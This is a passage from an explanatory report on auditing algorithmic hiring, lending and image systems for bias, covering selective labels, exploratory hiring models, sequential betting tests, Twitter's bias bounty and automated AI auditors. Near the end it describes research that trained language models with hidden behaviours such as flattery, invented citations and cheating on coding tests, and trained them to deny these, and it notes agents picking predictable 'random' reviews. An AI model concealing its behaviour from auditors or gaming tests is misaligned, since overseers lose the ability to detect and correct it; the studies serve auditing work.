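| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair on average, but a developer who saw only the last column would have chosen it as the fairest. Results from a single population can be misleading in the same way. In another experiment, the gap for logistic regression was 8.7% in the part of Boston where the researchers had trained it and 30.6% in another part.

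A developer testing a language model has many more choices, including the prompt, the format, the names and the output to measure. Suppose a biased model has a 10% chance of passing any one version of a test by luck. If the 22 versions that Tang and colleagues used were independent, the chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The versions overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but an outsider who sees one pass cannot tell how many failures came before it.

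Black and colleagues want regulators to demand the same evidence of reliability for fairness as for accuracy. They argue that courts already expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance or to a convenient choice of measure, so a company that claims its model is fair should have to show the same. They propose that developers:

- register their fairness tests before running them
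- document every analysis, including those with unfavourable results
- test on hypothetical populations that differ from the training data
- give deployers an easy way to check the system on their own data.

Registering tests in advance makes it harder to hide a bad result, but it doesn't reveal bias that nobody has thought to test for. A developer that had registered the name-swap test in 2023 and reported the result honestly would still have missed the dialect bias. Deployers could catch some of what the registered tests miss by checking their own data, if they know which applicants to compare.

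## Learning over time from the decisions a system makes

A deployer's records grow with every decision, so they may eventually reveal a failure that no test before release could find. But the records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed, and a deployer that keeps checking the data for disparities will sooner or later find one that is due to chance. Economists and statisticians have developed methods for both problems.

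### How a mistaken rule confirms itself

Suppose an employer rejects everyone with a long gap in their employment history. The rule is a mistake, because 70% of applicants with a gap would do the job well, the same share as among applicants without one.

| Applicants | Decision | Would do the job well | What the employer's records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 without a gap | Hired | 70 | 70 did well, 30 did not |
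| 100 with a gap | Rejected | 70 | Nothing |

This is the problem of selective labels. Nothing in the records contradicts the rule, and a model trained on them has no example of a person with a gap who succeeded. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that lenders face the same problem, since a bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. The problem also affects attempts to replace a bad rule. D’Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

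A rule like this can start with bad luck. If the employer once hired five people with gaps, there was a 16% chance that two or fewer would do well. An employer that then stops hiring such people never discovers its error. An employer that overrates a group does discover its error, because it hires more of the group's members and sees how they perform. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) found, in a mathematical model of hiring, that employers rarely hired minority workers and so went on underestimating them. Even a slight imbalance in the sizes of the groups often had this effect. The paper recommends temporary measures to get employers out of this situation, such as a hiring subsidy or the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview minority candidates.

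Statisticians often correct for missing data by using the people they observed to estimate outcomes for similar people they did not observe. That cannot work in the example, because the employer hired nobody with a gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail under selective labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. Without further assumptions, the data may give only a range. In the table, the share of all 200 applicants who would do well could be from 35%, if every rejected applicant would have failed, to 85%, if every one would have done well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what can still be inferred about an algorithm's fairness and accuracy when the decision-maker saw something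 the records omit.

### A hiring model with a bonus for uncertainty

Another approach is to collect the missing outcomes by interviewing some applicants for whom the model has little data. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large US company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

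The researchers trained models on applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire a person it interviewed. The inputs covered education, work history, race and sex. Each model then chose whom to interview from 39,947 applications made between January 2018 and April 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. This was an exercise on old records, so no real applicant gained or lost an interview. Across two versions of the paper, the researchers compared three models:

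- The static model learned from the early interviews and never changed.
- The updating model added the outcomes of the people it selected to its training data and retrained after every 100 applicants.
- The exploring model also updated, but it gave applicants a bonus for uncertainty.

The exploring model used an upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances:

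score = predicted chance of being hired + α × bonus

bonus = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

x is the list of facts about the applicant, and x̄ is the average of such lists. V is a table of numbers (a matrix) that adds up how far past interviewees differed from the average on each fact and combination of facts. Multiplying by its inverse, V⁻¹, makes the bonus large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that were rare among past interviewees. The weight α sets how much exploration counts. Li and colleagues chose 1.96, so the score is roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of being hired.

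With a single yes/no fact, V is one number, and the bonus is the applicant's distance from the average divided by the square root of V. Suppose 100 of 2,500 past interviewees went to a community college. The average is 0.04, and V is 2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 96. An applicant who went to a community college therefore gets a bonus of (1 − 0.04) ÷ √96, or about 0.10.

| Past interviewees from community colleges | Applicant | Predicted chance | 1.96 × bonus | Score |
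|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 2,500 | Community college | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 100 of 2,500 | Other | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 400 of 2,800 | Community college | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 400 of 2,800 | Other | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

At first the model ranks the community college applicant higher despite the lower prediction. After 300 more interviews that leave the prediction unchanged, it ranks the other applicant higher. If the interviews had gone better than expected, the prediction would have risen and the community college applicant would have kept the higher rank.

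### Whom each model selected

The two models in the published paper chose very different people:

| | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | 34% | Unknown |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Updating model | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

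The static model appears only in an earlier draft, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021). Just 2% of the applicants it selected for interviews were Black or Hispanic. The company would have hired an estimated 24% of the people it selected, compared with 35% for the updating model and 33% for the exploring one. Updating alone therefore improved the model's choices considerably but did little for groups that were rare in its data. How much exploring lowers the hiring rate is less certain, since the gap between the updating and exploring models was two percentage points in the draft and five in the published paper.

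Li and colleagues emphasise that the exploring model increased diversity without a diversity target. But it would also have failed the four-fifths rule. Based on the shares in the table, it selected Asian applicants at about 0.4 times the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants combined. The recruiters and the updating model would have failed too, because they selected Black and Hispanic applicants at about 0.6 and 0.2 times the rate of White applicants, respectively. An employer that adopted the exploring model could therefore face a claim from Asian applicants instead of Black and Hispanic applicants.

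The model's use of race also raises a legal problem, because treating applicants differently by race may be direct discrimination. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, close to the share among applicants. The White share fell to 23%, while the Asian share rose to 63%. Asian applicants gained because the model no longer counted being Asian as a common trait, and their education and work histories were more unusual. The estimated hiring rate fell only modestly.

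A quota performed much worse. When the researchers made an ordinary prediction model select each group in proportion to its share of applicants, the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. Because applications arrived continuously, the quota applied to each batch of 100. The model therefore had to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong or weak the candidates were, while the exploring model could select several from one batch and none from the next.

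### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

Most of the people the models chose never had an interview, so the hiring rates in the table also have the selective labels problem. Li and colleagues checked the rates in three ways.

The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters, ranked the people the company had interviewed by each model's score, and took the top half of each ranking. The company had hired 16.6% of the interviewees who were only in the exploring model's top half, and 6.3% of those who were only in the imitating model's. This comparison uses real outcomes, but because it covers only interviewees, it would miss any skill recruiters had in screening out weak candidates before the interviews.

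The published rates of 32% and 27% come from weighting. Each interviewed person whom a model would also have chosen counts for

weight = 1 ÷ the chance that recruiters would interview someone with that CV

Suppose a model selects 100 career changers and 100 recent graduates. Recruiters interviewed 5 of the career changers, and the company hired 1. They interviewed 20 of the graduates, and the company hired 6. Each interviewed career changer represents 20 people and each interviewed graduate represents 5, so the estimate is 20 + 30 = 50 hires out of 200, or 25%. One career changer's hire accounts for 20 of the 50, which shows how uncertain such estimates become for people recruiters seldom interviewed.

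Weighting also assumes that recruiters had no useful information missing from the data. This is fairly plausible here, because they never met the applicants and saw little more than the researchers did. Li and colleagues could test this assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were far stricter than others. If recruiters were spotting weak candidates by signs missing from the data, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

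The same random assignment identifies borderline applicants, who were interviewed only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it adds little support for the exploring model. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a general method from the same idea, that a person rejected by one official might have been accepted by another.

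Together, the checks are good evidence that both models would have chosen people the company was more likely to hire. They are much weaker evidence about who would have done the job well. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, and if the managers who made the final decisions were biased, the models would have learned that bias.

The records were also a poor test of learning, because a model could learn only from applicants whom both it and the recruiters had selected for an interview. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. They therefore ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would hire every one it interviewed. The exploring model learned of the improvement quickly, while the updating model took much longer because it selected so few Black applicants. In simulations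 where a minority group's quality fell, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it selected, so it gives a group a chance to be evaluated without guaranteeing it a share of the interviews.

### Letting a random subset through

An employer can learn about rejected applicants without building an exploring model. In the interview with Smith, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, advised employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first screen and see how they fare. She recommended doing this regularly because the work may change faster than the algorithm.

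Selecting people at random avoids the hardest assumption in the weighting method. The employer knows each person's chance of selection because it set that chance, and no hidden judgement can influence the draw. The results also apply to the whole rejected group, including kinds of people nobody thought to ask about.

The weakness of a small random draw is that it includes few members of small groups. If the company in Li and colleagues' study had used 5% of its later interviews for randomly chosen rejected applicants, it would have interviewed about 114 of them over 16 months. Only about 15 would have been Black or Hispanic, and at the usual hiring rate one or two of them would have been hired. An employer could draw more heavily from groups it knows little about and weight the results to correct for this, but choosing by race would raise the legal problem again.

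The draw has to be truly random, so employers should use an ordinary random number generator instead of leaving it to an AI agent. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. When the requests had no identifiers, the models chose none of 384. Across 2,304 answers in the main test, they chose 78, and every choice fitted a simple rule, such as a request number divisible by 100. Anyone who knew the rule and controlled the numbers could have avoided review.

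### Watching a live system without constant false alarms

Comparing selection rates does not require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, so a deployer can monitor them from the first day. But a fixed-sample z-test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the tester chooses the sample size in advance and checks once. Checking at five equally spaced points as the data arrive raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, and checking at ten raises it to about 19%. The chance approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

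Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that the auditor can check after every decision. It works like a game in which an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. Each round uses one person from group A and one from group B. The outcome is 1 for a person the system selects and 0 for anyone else:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (A's outcome − B's outcome)]

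The bet, λ, is a number between −1 and 1 that the auditor must fix before seeing the pair. It is positive if the auditor bets that the system favours group A, and negative if the auditor bets that it favours group B. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept, so a rate of 5% gives a threshold of 20.

If the system selects both groups at the same rate, the difference averages zero and the bettor's wealth stays the same on average. No stopping rule can make such a game profitable on average. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If that happened in more than 5% of audits of fair systems, average wealth would exceed its starting value of 1, because wealth in the other audits can't be negative. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the auditor looks and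 whenever the audit ends.

Suppose the system selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the auditor sets λ at 0.2.

| Pair | Chance | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only A selected | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1.2 |
| Only B selected | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Both or neither selected | 0.48 | 1 |

Repeated multiplication is easier to follow with logarithms. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by 0.36 × ln 1.2 + 0.16 × ln 0.8, or about 0.030 per pair. It must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, so detection takes roughly 100 pairs. The number varies by chance, and most audits would need between about 50 and 170 pairs.

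Being able to check at any time makes the test somewhat slower. A z-test with a fixed sample would need about 97 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this gap. After 97 pairs, the betting test would have detected it only about half the time, but the auditor could continue testing.

The number of pairs needed also depends on the size of the bet, λ. With λ at 0.1, detecting the same gap takes about 170 pairs, and with the best value, 0.38, it takes about 76. At 0.8 the bettor usually goes broke, because the occasional losses outweigh the wins. The auditor does not know the best value in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start λ at 0 and adjust it after each pair based on the earlier results, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

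They also adapt the test to more realistic conditions. If several members of one group arrive before anyone from the other, the auditor can use their average outcome. An auditor who wants to ignore gaps smaller than some tolerance can subtract that tolerance from each difference and run one game in each direction, with the alarm set at 40. Five racial groups require four games and an alarm at 80, and the test then takes nearly 50% longer. The test can also use data from a sample that favoured some kinds of people, provided the auditor knows the chances of selection.

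Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census, and compared it with repeating an ordinary test on each new batch. The uncorrected repeated test raised far too many false alarms. In the few cases where it was quicker than the betting test, its false-alarm rate was above 50%. Making each successive test stricter fixed this when conditions were stable, but the corrected test was usually slower than the betting test. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, the corrected test sometimes exceeded its intended false-alarm limit, while the betting test did not.

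An auditor who wants to compare errors instead of selection rates again faces the selective labels problem, because outcomes are observed only for the people who were selected. Admitting some people at random, regardless of the screen's decision, can supply the missing outcomes, though slowly.

The guarantee also requires the game to be fair whenever the system is fair. If a hiring freeze coincides with a surge of applications from group B, the bettor may make money even though the model treats everyone alike. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes a severe failure of this kind, in which a related type of alarm, replayed on real streams of forecasts, sounded in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The study recommends running the finished monitor on data known to be clean and counting its alarms. It also found that the automatic response to the alarms had caused the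 damage, so a person should probably investigate before anyone changes the model.

A carefully designed monitor can avoid some of these false alarms. For example, loan defaults rise in a recession even if a bank's model ranks borrowers as accurately as before. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks only whether the model's scores still predict which loans will default.

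### Tests chosen in light of earlier results

A monitor compares groups that someone has already named. Auditors looking for unknown failures instead try a few cases, notice something odd and test more cases like it. This is efficient, but they can't use ordinary statistics to interpret the results, because they chose the cases for being likely to fail.

In May 2026, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues extended betting to this kind of search in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They define a failure mode as any subgroup that makes up at least a set share of cases, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score falls below a set threshold. They test the hypothesis that no such subgroup exists. For each draw, the auditor picks a subgroup based on everything seen so far and takes a random case from it.

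Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is only 60%. Each result multiplies the auditor's wealth by the probability of that result at 60% accuracy divided by its probability at 85%. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40 ÷ 0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer by 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 0.71. The average multiplier is 1 if accuracy is exactly 85% and below 1 if accuracy is higher. The auditor therefore cannot expect to profit from a subgroup unless its accuracy is below 85%, so the test stays valid even when the auditor chooses subgroups based on earlier results. If accuracy is 60%, wealth reaches 20 after about 16 cases.

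An auditor who finds no failures may only have searched badly, so Zhou and colleagues use a second test to decide whether a system passes the audit. The test starts by assuming that the auditor will find a failure mode within a set number of cases. Once those cases are used up, correct answers count as evidence against this assumption, and the system passes if there are enough of them. The researchers prove that no valid test could reliably declare a pass any earlier.

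Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 difficult science questions, with simulated answers that were worse in chemistry. An automated auditor predicted from the wording of each question where the system was likely to fail, and improved its predictions as results came in. It found the weakness more often than auditors that had fixed their plans in advance. An auditor that already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode, and Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake a pass for proof that a system is sound. A pass would be proof only if the auditor's method were certain to find any failure mode eventually and the budget were large enough.

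The other experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without access to each question's category.

Neither experiment tested for discrimination, and the method could miss it. It checks whether every subgroup reaches a minimum standard, so a system that is 99% accurate for men and 86% accurate for women would pass at a threshold of 85%. A minimum subgroup size of 5% also excludes smaller minorities, although an auditor could lower it and test more cases.

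Auditors outside the company may have no access to live decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a test for an auditor who can only submit cases to the system and see its answers. The auditor stops as soon as there is enough evidence. An auditor who sees scores as well as yes/no decisions has more information, but testing the scores is only a substitute for testing the decisions.

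### Risk, cost and delay

Exploration is an experiment on people, and its seriousness depends on the decision. An extra interview does an applicant little harm, though someone else may lose the place. A loan to a person who cannot repay it leaves them in debt. In a welfare-fraud system, exploring would mean investigating people the model scores as low-risk. The usual defence of exploration is that a system that never explores also imposes risks, but always on the people it has underrated. This is persuasive for interviews and much less so for loans and investigations. Deployers in those fields can first learn from existing differences between lenient and strict officials, or have staff review the model's choices without acting on them, as Amsterdam did before its pilot.

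Exploration also means more interviews for employers. On the published estimates, 100 hires would take about 310 interviews with the updating model and 370 with the exploring one. Recruiters needed about 1,000, so a firm could switch from recruiters to the exploring model and still save a great deal of time. A firm that already uses a good prediction model would conduct about 60 extra interviews per 100 hires, but it would learn about applicants it would otherwise never see.

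The effort may be harder to justify for a small employer. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV sorter for academic hiring, found that asking a committee to label the CVs the model was least sure about increased the total reading. The resulting model was fine, but the committee spent its time on CVs it would otherwise have skipped. The audit favours using software to order the pile and leaving the decisions to people.

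Monitoring has the opposite drawback, because it learns from harm that has already happened. The smaller the gap, the more people it affects before the alarm sounds, even with the best possible bet:

| Selection rates | Pairs before the alarm, on average | Selections lost by the less favoured group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 76 | 15 |
| 55% and 45% | 300 | 30 |
| 52% and 48% | 1,870 | 75 |

Some of this harm is avoidable. Chugg and colleagues note that their test also works on data already collected, if the auditor reveals the results one at a time. A deployer could therefore run it on stored applications before release, and then on new applications while staff still make the decisions. After release, the deployer would monitor the system to catch later changes.

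Without a monitor, the harm can continue for years. Black applicants to the affected pymetrics positions faced an average gap in selection rates of about 29 percentage points. If the rates were 60% and 31%, a monitor using a well-chosen bet would detect the gap after about 36 pairs of applicants, and these positions received hundreds of applications from Black people on average. A vendor monitoring all 772 tested positions would need a much higher threshold to avoid false alarms, but even if it divided the 5% false-alarm rate equally among them, it would need only about 117 pairs to detect the same gap in one position. The monitor would still need demographic data, which most pymetrics applicants did not provide.

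## Searching for failures nobody has listed, from Twitter's bias bounty to automated auditors

A monitor detects only the failures its operator listed, so someone has to try cases the developer never considered. Twitter's users did this on their own in 2020, and a year later the company offered prizes for doing it. Researchers have since built AI systems that look for weaknesses in other AI systems.

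### Twitter's photo cropping

In January 2018 Twitter (now X) began using a machine-learning model to crop photos for previews. The model predicts saliency, or how likely each part of an image is to draw people's eyes, and its developers trained it on recordings of where volunteers looked in pictures. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter*, by three Twitter employees (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the software lays a grid over the photo, scores every point, and crops the photo to the preview's shape around the highest-scoring point. If two people stand far apart, the preview may show only one of them.

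In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the previews favoured Madland's face over a Black colleague's. Other users tried more photos over the weekend. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* reports that the preview of an image containing both Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell showed McConnell. Users also complained that previews of women showed their bodies instead of their faces. These were single examples, but when one user ran 92 trials with a standard set of portraits on a white background, the model chose Black faces more often than white ones.

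Twitter had already tested the model for bias. As the company explained in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), its staff put two faces in one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They ran 200 trials for each of four pairings (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female) and found no racial or gender bias.

A test of that size can detect only large disparities, because in 200 trials luck alone can easily move the result up to 7 points either side of 50%. Yee and colleagues later ran 10,000 trials per pairing, using photos of celebrities:

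| First group and second group | How often the model chose the first | Chance that 200 trials would detect this |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% | About 60% |
| White and Black people | 54% | About 20% |
| White women and Black women | 57% | About 50% |
| White men and Black men | 52% | About 10% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | Over 95% |

The last column uses the usual 5% significance threshold and assumes that the photos in the two tests were similar. On that assumption, the first test would probably have missed the racial disparity even if the staff had done everything right. The first test did not compare combinations of race and sex. If it had, it would almost certainly have caught the largest gap, between white women and Black men. The later figures are precise only for this collection of celebrities, which included just 213 photos of white women.

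When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, so the cause was not simply that the model scored white faces higher. They suspect that contrast matters, since most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. This would also explain the user's opposite result on white backgrounds, but they call the explanation speculative. Cropping around a single point makes small differences in score more important. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.50, every viewer sees the first face.

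Twitter's researchers found little support for the complaint about women's bodies. They examined 100 tall photos of each sex, and at most three in 100 were cropped away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, then ran Twitter's model on 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, with company logos in the background. The crop centred on the woman's body in 138 photos (41%), and the share ranged from 19% to 79% between events. The model had often picked out a logo at body height. Google's and Apple's cropping tools kept the face in nearly every photo.

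The two results are compatible. Twitter's team had correctly identified text and numbers as the cause but had not tested the kind of photo in which they are common. As with pymetrics, a test on one population was weak evidence about another.

In May 2021 Twitter stopped cropping standard photos in its mobile apps. The company concluded in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that how to crop a picture "is a decision best made by people". Yee and colleagues argued that even a model with perfectly equal rates would take away users' control over how they present themselves. Unlike a repair, removing the feature also dealt with any failures nobody had found yet.

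### What the bounty found

Kyra Yee, who co-wrote the study, thought it "pretty limited in scope", partly because it reduced race to Black and white. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the company's machine-learning ethics team therefore organised a contest modelled on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, anyone could examine the cropping model and its code and submit evidence of harm. More than 30 individuals and teams did so, including a high school student.

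Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the five prize-winning entries:

| Prize | Finding |
|---|---|
| First | The model prefers faces that look younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more feminine |
| Second | It rarely chooses people with white hair, and tends to pass over wheelchair users in group photos |
| Third | It prefers English text to Arabic text in memes |
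| Most innovative | It prefers emoji with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | Adding a plain border to a photo prevents the cropping |

Twitter's study had covered only race and sex. The winning entries added age, weight, disability and language, and other entries raised possible harms to veterans and religious groups. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, wrote a tool that altered faces to make the model more likely to choose them, and then looked at what had changed. This method is particularly suited to finding unknown failures because the altered faces show which traits matter, so the tester doesn't need to list them in advance.

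The findings are better treated as leads than as measurements, since the team had less than 48 hours to read and grade all the entries. Grading was also harder than in a security contest, where an attack either works or fails, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Twitter's scoring system gave more points for problems that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on small groups such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms. The team did add "honorable mentions" for important findings that had scored too low to win.

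Twitter paid only $7,000 in prizes, though a member of its ethics team said that finding the same biases "would have taken us a year". In *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril estimates that this equals about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and notes that roughly 25 participants received nothing. Companies pay far more for security flaws, over $10,000 each on average, because customers care about security and the law requires firms to disclose data breaches. Kayser-Bril doubts that bias bounties will attract many skilled people until regulators create a similar incentive. Twitter had also chosen a fairly unimportant algorithm, which users could already test by posting pictures, rather than the one that ranks posts or selects advertisements.

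Twitter announced the contest as "a one-off challenge". Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, hoped to make it permanent, but Twitter laid off nearly the whole team in November 2022. Other companies have since run their own bias bounties, according to Communications of the ACM's *First, There Were Bug Bounties. Now, Here Come the Bias Bounties*.

### Naming companies in public

Outsiders can also search without an invitation if a company sells access to its system. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The standard test collections at the time consisted mostly of photos of lighter-skinned people, so a product could do badly on darker-skinned women and still have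 a high average accuracy. All three products fit this pattern, with error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with two more companies, Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
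|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved considerably, while the two that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates close to those it had found. This suggests that public criticism of a named product leads the company to improve it, and that competitors don't necessarily check their own products for the same fault. But the comparison is not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The second audit also used the same photos as the first, so the named companies may have improved more on faces like these than on others.

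### How an automated auditor searches

*Gender Shades* began with a suspicion about skin colour and sex. An automated auditor is meant to come up with suspicions as well as test them. It is a language model with access to the system under test. It proposes a weakness, writes tests for it, reads the results, groups the errors and chooses the next tests based on what it found. The hard part is making sure that the tests are sound and that an error reflects a failure mode rather than a single mistake.

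In November 2026 Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, described an auditor that checks both. Its targets are AI agents, language models with software that lets them carry out tasks in several steps, such as analysing data and saving a report. The process has four stages:

1. **Build a test.** The auditor turns an existing task into a new one, with its own files, instructions, automatic checker and model solution. The model solution must pass and doing nothing must fail. A separate AI reviewer then looks for shortcuts and missing instructions.
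2. **Explain the failure.** If the agent fails, the auditor identifies the mistake, the condition that seems to trigger it, and what the agent should have done.
3. **Try to reproduce it.** The auditor writes new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. It needs at least three, and the mistake must recur in at least two-thirds of them to count as a general behaviour of the agent.
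4. **Group the failures.** The auditor puts failures with the same cause together and writes a description that must fit every member of the group and none of the most similar failures outside it.

Suppose a screening agent in a hiring audit rejects a nurse whose CV has a two-year gap for childcare. In the third stage, the auditor might write CVs for accountants and teachers with the same gap, in different layouts, to see whether the agent rejects them for the same reason. It would also need matching CVs without the gap, to check that the gap caused any rejections.

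Huang and colleagues ran the auditor on 22 combinations of models and software. It collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions, many of them more useful than a general label such as "incomplete work". One group of agents, for example, kept planning a necessary step without carrying it out. Two human reviewers accepted 90% of a sample of the descriptions, but they also accepted about 17% of similar descriptions that belonged to other groups.

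Most of the 536 descriptions should not count as established failure modes. In one part of the study, the auditor had time to try reproducing only 119 of 239 explanations, and it tested only 94 of those on the required three new tasks. Among those 94, the mistake met the standard for a general behaviour in 20 cases and never recurred in 48. A plausible explanation of a single failure was therefore usually wrong, or too specific to predict another.

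The auditor's tests were often faulty too. Of 1,451 attempts to build a test, 349 failed the basic check and the AI reviewer rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that would have let an agent pass without doing the work. Without such a review, an automated search would report many failures and many passes that were really errors in the tests.

### Planted failures and real ones

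Counting the failures an auditor finds does not show how many it missed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues avoided this problem in *AuditBench* (February 2026) by planting the failures themselves. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained each into a language model in two ways. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, again in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

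Their auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, wrote up to a fixed amount of text, and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
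| Conversation, plus a method that adjusts the target's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last method made models report faults they did not have, so the auditor followed false leads. Tools that revealed good evidence did not always help either. One tool showed that a model was reacting to the format of programming contests, which strongly suggested that it had learned to cheat on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

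In one planted behaviour that resembles discrimination, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation, because it had no reason to mention an employer. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic staff, and the auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

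These results help compare tools, but they don't measure the share of unknown failures an auditor would find in a real system. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by a short burst of training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. The auditor also knew there was something to find, and it needed only one correct guess out of ten to succeed. A developer would have to investigate all ten. But planted behaviours may be harder to find in one respect, because an ordinary biased model hasn't been trained to hide its bias.

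The larger difficulty in finding discrimination is that a disparity, unlike most of the planted behaviours, often isn't visible in a single conversation. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names, for example, was a gap of only about 2 points in callback rates, which an auditor reading a few dozen conversations would not notice. The auditor could still propose the comparison, and a conventional statistical test could then measure the gap. It may be most useful for suggesting comparisons that people have overlooked.

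### Dividing the work between people and AI

People are better placed than a model to judge whether an answer is harmful in context, but they run out of ideas and time. Park, Barreto and colleagues tested a way of combining people and models in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026). They asked 71 students, most with no experience of this work, to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI assistants, and about half did the assisted session first. One assistant suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and the third drafted a report.

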